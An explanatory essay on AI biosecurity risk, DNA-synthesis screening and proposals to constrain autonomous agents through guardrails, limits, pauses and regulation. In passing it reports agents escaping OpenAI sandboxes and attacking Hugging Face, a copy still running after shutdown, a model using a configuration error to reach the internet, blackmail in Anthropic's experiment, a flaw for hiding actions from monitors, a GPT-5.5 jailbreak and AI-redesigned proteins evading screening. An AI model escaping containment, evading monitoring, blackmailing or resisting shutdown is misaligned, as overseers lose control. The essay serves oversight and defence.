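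Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. How much that step matters depends on what was holding the person back. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of acquiring the knowledge, 20% of getting the materials, 5% of managing the laboratory work and 30% of releasing the result. These invented numbers give an overall chance of 0.27%. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.30%, while doubling the chance of managing the laboratory work would raise it to 0.54%. Much of the debate is therefore about whether AI can improve a beginner's laboratory work.

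Some people may already be trying to misuse AI in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases in which users hid what country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that they wanted a weapon, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country and some people have to hide their location to use it at all.

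### Agents at work in biology

Agents can already do some scientific work on a large scale. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 of Anthropic's agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences. One agent found a repeating pattern that may belong to an unknown enzyme system. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But the company hasn't established what the sequences do. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, also says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding.

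Agents can also direct physical experiments if somebody gives them a laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested over 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a standard protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The project had an expensive facility and the support of two companies that wanted it to work, so it provides little evidence of what a beginner could do alone.

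AI helps beginners a lot when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners using AI models with beginners using only the internet, on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, because the beginners didn't get the models' best answers. An agent that needs less direction from its user might use more of the model's ability.

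### A trial in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That summer, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to find out whether such scores mean that a beginner could do the work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

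The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The organizers set the goals but didn't explain how to reach them. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

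| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed that task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The AI group also finished the easiest core task about six days sooner and did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So AI seems to have helped people get further, though it didn't help more of them finish.

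After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. This analysis was post hoc, meaning they hadn't planned it before the trial. Post-hoc results deserve less trust because researchers can choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most interesting answer.

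### What nine successes can establish

AI made no significant difference to the trial's main result, but this doesn't show that it had no effect. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the groups would have been almost exactly equal, and with two more, the AI group would have been ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing this result.

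Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for the models and beginners it tested. That surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. On average, they forecast a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both the beginners' ability and how much AI would help them.

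Whether a 1.4-fold increase would be "meaningful" depends partly on the harm involved. If AI raised the success rate of a thousand student projects by that much, the increase would not be dangerous. The same increase in the yearly chance of a pandemic would be very serious if that chance was already one in a hundred, and much less serious if it was one in a million. Nobody knows the starting chance well enough to say how serious the increase would be.

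The trial also differed from a real attempt, in some ways that made the work easier and others that made it harder. The participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which are two of the hardest things for an attacker to get. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a project. But they couldn't study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

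The result is especially hard to apply to agents from late 2026, because the participants mostly used chatbots and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only in the trial's last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to AI with extra tools, such as a connection to laboratory equipment. Results from a comparable trial with 2026 models do not appear to be available yet.

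### Bad advice or clumsy hands

A later study of the trial's records suggests that newer models might do better. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND read what participants had asked the AI and written in their notebooks. They concentrated on the task of choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer before starting the work by hand.

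The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used both the right materials and a procedure that could have worked, and 12 successes out of 29 is a success rate of 41%.

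So the models' wrong advice accounts for some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Of the 29 beginners who chose correctly, 41% succeeded and the other 17 failed. Better advice would not necessarily bring all beginners up to that rate, because the 29 may have chosen correctly by being more careful or understanding more biology, which would probably help them at the bench too.

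### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Many biologists think people who worry about AI pay too little attention to tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from practice and can't easily put into words. This is a strong objection to using a model's exam score to measure danger, and the trial supports it. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because movements are easier to learn by watching. The group with AI also found it less useful as the weeks went by.

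In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a completely new kind of failure takes years of experience. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and think a dangerous project needs less expert judgment than critics assume.

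They are probably right that basic skills are within most people's reach. But the trial's participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and about 94% didn't complete the core sequence. Also, if well over 100,000 Americans learn basic laboratory skills each year and biological attacks remain extremely rare, something other than a lack of basic skill must be stopping nearly all of them. Most presumably don't want to hurt anybody, and the few who do may lack materials or the more advanced skills.

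Others reply that AI could coach an unskilled attacker through each step, for example by looking at photographs of the work. About 60% of the trial's AI group uploaded images, but participants who uploaded more images or used AI more didn't do noticeably better on the easiest core task. An agent that remembered every earlier attempt and asked for a photograph at the right moment could plausibly be a better coach, but this still needs to be tested.

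A person could also pay trained staff at a contract laboratory to do some of the work. Those staff can ask what the work is for, refuse it or report the customer, so the laboratory is a second place to stop an attacker, but only if it checks its customers carefully. The owner of an automated laboratory can also step in. In the GPT-5 experiment, software chose and ran thousands of experiments, but Ginkgo owned the machines and could have switched them off. If such machines become cheap enough to own privately, the objection that attackers lack hands-on skill will be much weaker.

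*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to people with training may matter more than its help to beginners. A trained biologist can notice when a model is wrong and already knows how to do the bench work. War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that AI already beats experts at some design work but can't invent a new virus from nothing or let anyone make one without the usual biological supplies.

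### Precaution and proof

Developers have had to decide how to release their models while these arguments remain unsettled. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could do multi-step research, browse the web and run code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

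OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers and monitors that are always on, according to *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. The agent had done better than o3 on some tests. It answered four of ten hard biology questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Ten questions are too few to establish much, and answering them is very different from making a weapon.

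Adding safeguards without proof of danger was still reasonable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would give an attacker real help, and that such help would cause $2 billion of expected harm. The expected loss is $100 million, so safeguards that cost $20 million and prevent most of it are worth buying, even though the model is probably harmless. A developer's decision to add safeguards is therefore only weak evidence that its model is dangerous.

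Anthropic mainly distinguishes between known and novel weapons. It describes a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits who can develop a novel one. In September 2026, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

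Anthropic's statement about CB-1 goes further than OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent, because Anthropic judged that the model has the ability. That judgment is based on tests, and no one has seen a beginner make a weapon with Claude's help. Anthropic was more cautious about another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saying it was "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to people trying to develop such weapons, so the models might have met the threshold under the old wording. The company regards the change as a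 clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model could, for instance, make a team of existing experts much faster without replacing any of them.

Outsiders can only partly check the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found its strategic judgment and ideas inadequate. These exercises are better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but their results depend on how skilled the people were and how long they tried.

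### Checking orders for DNA

All of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. RAND tested several open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A defence that works whichever model an attacker uses, or even if they use none, is therefore appealing.

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from outside companies. In DNA-order screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between having biological knowledge on a computer and being able to use it. An agent with a perfect plan for a weapon may therefore still be unable to get the DNA it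 needs.

Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a 2024 US government framework that made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It is easy for AI companies to support screening because DNA suppliers bear most of the cost.

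NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the government's standards agency, NIST, has tested. The policy also requires benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The full policy takes effect in October 2027.

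The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who include most of the people one would worry about. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but criticizes this gap and some vague wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use, which remain a risk. NIST also has much to do in little time, and its funding is uncertain.

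If 95 out of 100 suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who picks one at random has a 5% chance of avoiding a check. A determined buyer can improve those odds by looking for one of the other five, some of which may be abroad. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and calls for screening to be on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

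AI can also weaken the screening. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the suppliers' software in computer tests. The study didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies had distributed fixes before it appeared. Screening doesn't depend on any particular AI model, but it has to be updated as AI changes, and Hindustan Times sensibly concludes that somebody has to keep paying for the updates.

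*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a Homeland Security Newswire summary of a RAND strategy, reports that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that governments and other well-funded groups could get round them. Against those groups, it matters more to deter an attack and to detect a weapons project before anyone uses the weapon. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparation, which would save lives in a natural pandemic even if nobody ever built a weapon with AI.

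## Proposals to limit or avoid autonomous agents

Most proposals for reducing the risks from agents are about the AI itself, unlike DNA screening. Some researchers would forbid certain agents or replace them with a different kind of AI. Others would restrict what an agent can access at work, or require developers to slow down and pass tests before a release.

### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set. They would accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. At the four levels below full autonomy, a developer decides which code the agent can use and can block, for example, all messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a block in a way nobody foresaw.

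The online shop's refund agent has five tools, which let it look up an order, read the returns policy, pay a refund, write a log entry and message the customer. The shop can work out the worst that each tool could do. If the shop adds a tool that runs any program, it can no longer do this, because one program might email the customer list to a stranger and another might delete the orders.

Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

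Ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, so whether they have crossed this line depends on whether their limits hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from sandboxes OpenAI had put them in. A developer can therefore build a fully autonomous agent by accident, by leaving a flaw in the sandbox. In practice, a ban in these terms would require developers to contain their agents, and they could comply only by testing whether the agents can escape. Mitchell and colleagues call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

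A more serious objection is that agents can do a lot of harm without writing any code. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment needed only email, and a refund agent that misapplies the policy could lose the shop nearly £1 million a year using only its five fixed tools. A ban on every agent that runs its own code would also cover many that work on isolated machines and can hardly hurt anyone.

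Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that they called the lower levels less risky, not safe, and that a shop can put a cap on each of five tools. But that suggests that what an agent's code can access matters more than whether the agent writes code.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. They are responding to people who defend full autonomy because they expect such a system to require it and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. With some human control, people could probably still get much of this benefit. For example, an AI could design a better battery, and a person could decide whether to approve the factory.

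### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio would keep the intelligence and leave out the goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its central part, the Predictor. The Predictor estimates how likely a statement y is to be true, given some context x:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

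Q is the Predictor's answer. P is the Bayesian posterior, the probability we get by updating a prior estimate on the evidence.

Take the customer with the cracked lid. A language model learns from messages like hers what people tend to write. The Predictor's training data would instead record that she claimed the lid was cracked, and leave open whether it was. Suppose 5% of kettles arrive cracked, 80% of the people who receive one complain, and 0.5% of the people with intact kettles complain falsely. The chance that she is telling the truth is then:

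(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 89%

For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as "the courier dropped the parcel". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answer over them. A person can read the statements as an explanation.

The Predictor also never receives a reward for what happens after it answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. If a developer rewarded a fraud forecaster whenever fraud fell the following month, the forecaster could learn to exaggerate the risk, because frightened employees refuse more claims. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward for exaggerating. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that today's models learn to care about the effects of their answers because developers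 train them to please.

### Checking an agent's next action

A company could also use the Predictor as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of a particular harm with and without the action. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if the difference is above a threshold.

Here are some invented cases for the refund agent, in which the harm is that a thief gets the money and the threshold is 2:

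| Proposed action | Chance of harm if the agent acts | Chance if it does nothing | Difference in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.6 | Allowed |
| Refund to a new bank account | 2% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Blocked |
| Receipt sent to an account a thief may already control | 30% | 28% | 0.1 | Allowed |

The receipt goes out despite the high chance of theft because sending it hardly changes that chance. When the guardrail blocks an action, the shop can pass the case to an employee.

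### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Few possible Predictors would do this, and training does not reward it.

If a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But if all 20 had the same cause, it could be as high as 10%. For example, the training data might contain nothing about a new kind of fraud, and the Predictor would underestimate it every time. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it measures safety against the best estimate the data allow, not against the truth, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

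The method depends heavily on labelling text correctly, since a false claim that enters the data as a fact would mislead the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes their paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. So LawZero has given reasons to think such a system would be safe, but the proof is not evidence that it would work well enough to be useful.

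### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against this approach in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He uses "tool AI" to mean an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to act. He argues that companies will prefer agents because waiting for a person to read and act on each answer slows the work. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

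The spread of agents since 2023 supports his economic argument. The Predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent. A harness could query it for which of the refund agent's possible actions is most likely to close the case, carry out that action, add the result to the context and repeat the query. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this, and LawZero is itself researching agents built on the Predictor.

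Their answer is to put the goals in ordinary code that people can inspect, and to have the guardrail check what that code does. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that fits onto existing models. Gwern's economic argument is much weaker against a guardrail, because a company can keep its agent. But if the guardrail wrongly blocked 5% of the 1,200 daily actions in the earlier example, a reviewer would have 60 extra cases a day. At two minutes each, that is two hours' work, which many companies could accept.

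His claim about intelligence is harder to answer. If agents come to understand the world better than predictors do, the guardrail will have to judge actions whose consequences it understands less well than the agent does. We won't know whether they do until somebody can compare a Scientist AI with the leading agents on the same problems.

Without a harness to act on its answers, the Predictor would help employees instead of replacing them. The shop's employee would see the 89% and decide on the refund herself. Bengio would welcome that, since he has said that developers should prioritize safety and scientific advances instead of replacing jobs, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. But an employer that wants to save on wages has little reason to buy the Predictor.

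### Limits on the refund agent

The shop doesn't have to wait for a new kind of AI, because it can restrict the agent it already has:

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the card that paid, up to the price of the order | An outsider who tries to redirect the money, or a £450 refund for a £45 kettle | A refund that the policy rules out |
| The agent can open only the order it is working on | A leak of the whole customer list | A leak of that one order |
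| A £2,000 daily cap | A sudden flood of payments | Smaller losses every day |
| Payments wait 24 hours | Any mistaken refund that somebody notices in time | A mistake that nobody looks for |
| A log that the agent can't edit | Nothing by itself, but employees can use it to find errors | Everything, if nobody reads it |
| A shutdown that cancels the agent's logins and waiting payments | Further payments | Money that has already gone |

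Suppose the shop gets 200 claims a day and 40 of them deserve refunds, which total £1,800. One morning a software update changes how the system displays dates, and the agent starts to treat every order as less than thirty days old. Without limits, it would pay all 200 claims, or £9,000. The cap stops it after 44 refunds, or £1,980. Because payments wait a day, an employee who sees that the agent has hit the cap can stop all 44 before any money leaves. She then needs the log to work out which to pay.

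A smaller fault could go on much longer. If the agent wrongly approves four extra claims a day, the total is also £1,980, which is within the cap, and the shop loses about £66,000 a year. Someone would have to check a sample of the log to find the fault.

These limits also do almost nothing for a customer whose honest claim the agent refuses, because an agent that refuses everybody never reaches the cap and makes no payments to reverse. To protect these customers, the shop needs an alert for a sudden rise in refusals and an easy way for them to reach a person.

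Closing the program may not be enough to shut down an agent. Payments may still be pending, and another copy may be running elsewhere, as OpenAI found six days after its staff had reported that everything was off. The shop should keep a list of where its agent runs and which logins it has. It could also switch the agent off for an afternoon now and then to check that the switch works and that someone can still handle refunds by hand.

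These limits cost money, so companies will be tempted to loosen them. A 24-hour wait annoys every honest customer but helps only when something goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues give companies a practical way to tighten the limits again. Their procedure treats an agent's abilities and permissions separately, so a company can reduce the permissions after a bad month without reassessing the abilities. They also warn that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures tend to come from bad design. At the shop, for example, someone might set the cap at £20,000 by mistake.

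Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop an agent that exceeds its authority. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which the institutions it regulates would classify models partly by their autonomy and the actions they can take, and would need a way to override, suspend or deactivate them. An online shop has no such regulator, so the limits on its agents depend on its own caution and its fear of having to pay compensation.

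### Pauses by the developers

Limits set by employers can't prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach, because the agents involved were still internal to OpenAI. Some proposals apply to developers instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. A company can admit evaluators without the cooperation of other companies, which coordinating the pace would require. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

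Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the September pause in training to strengthen its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told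 the reviewers it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Hindustan Times remarks that AI companies often call for slower development but never seem to follow through. This is a little unfair, since companies have paused training runs, which costs money. But these pauses were more like stopping a production line for repairs. Each company decided when to restart, and none of the pauses limited how capable the next model could be.

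### Tests, audits and laws

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders initially signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want shared reporting of serious incidents and mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

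The organizers of the countries' call for international oversight of AI deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The call isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The call also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails a test.

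That omission matters because a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but it had no obligation to wait for the Institute, which couldn't properly test the final version before release.

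The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes what they find. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

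Officials and the companies set dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could spend its first month without a minimum standard to audit against. The companies also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

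The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those rules require human oversight, so they matter more than the rules for developers to an employer that wants to replace its recruiters with agents.

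California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. Under the law as passed, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so a similar breach would qualify only on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

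### The case against slowing down

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI would have done. Suppose AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a six-month pause delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 50,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Judged on lives alone, the pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by at least 0.05 percentage points. A pause might not achieve even that small reduction, because if nobody fixes anything, it may only postpone the disaster. Supporters therefore have to explain what developers would do with the time. OpenAI found and fixed flaws during its September pause, which is some evidence that a short pause can be useful.

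Rivals abroad may also catch up. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer. If only American companies paused for six months, they could lose their whole lead, perhaps to less careful developers. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against mandatory testing, since six weeks of tests would use up a quarter to half of that lead. The lead might also shrink more slowly than the calendar suggests, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models, which would come out later.

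An agreement that included China would reduce the problem further. According to InfoCom, Stubb wants both China and the United States to join his initiative and thinks some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. But neither government is likely to trust the other's promises unless it can check them, which is why the call mentions verification.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would barely affect OpenAI but might force a start-up with $30 million in revenue to close. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers or the most capable models, as the EU and California do. Ferguson isn't against enforcement, and his agency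 is investigating several leading AI companies under existing law.

Weak enforcement is perhaps the most practical objection, since rules would burden careful companies while careless ones ignored them. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carry on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. Fines are the more realistic threat, because the European Commission can fine a developer for inadequate testing without proving, as a prosecutor in a hacking case must, that anyone intended a break-in.
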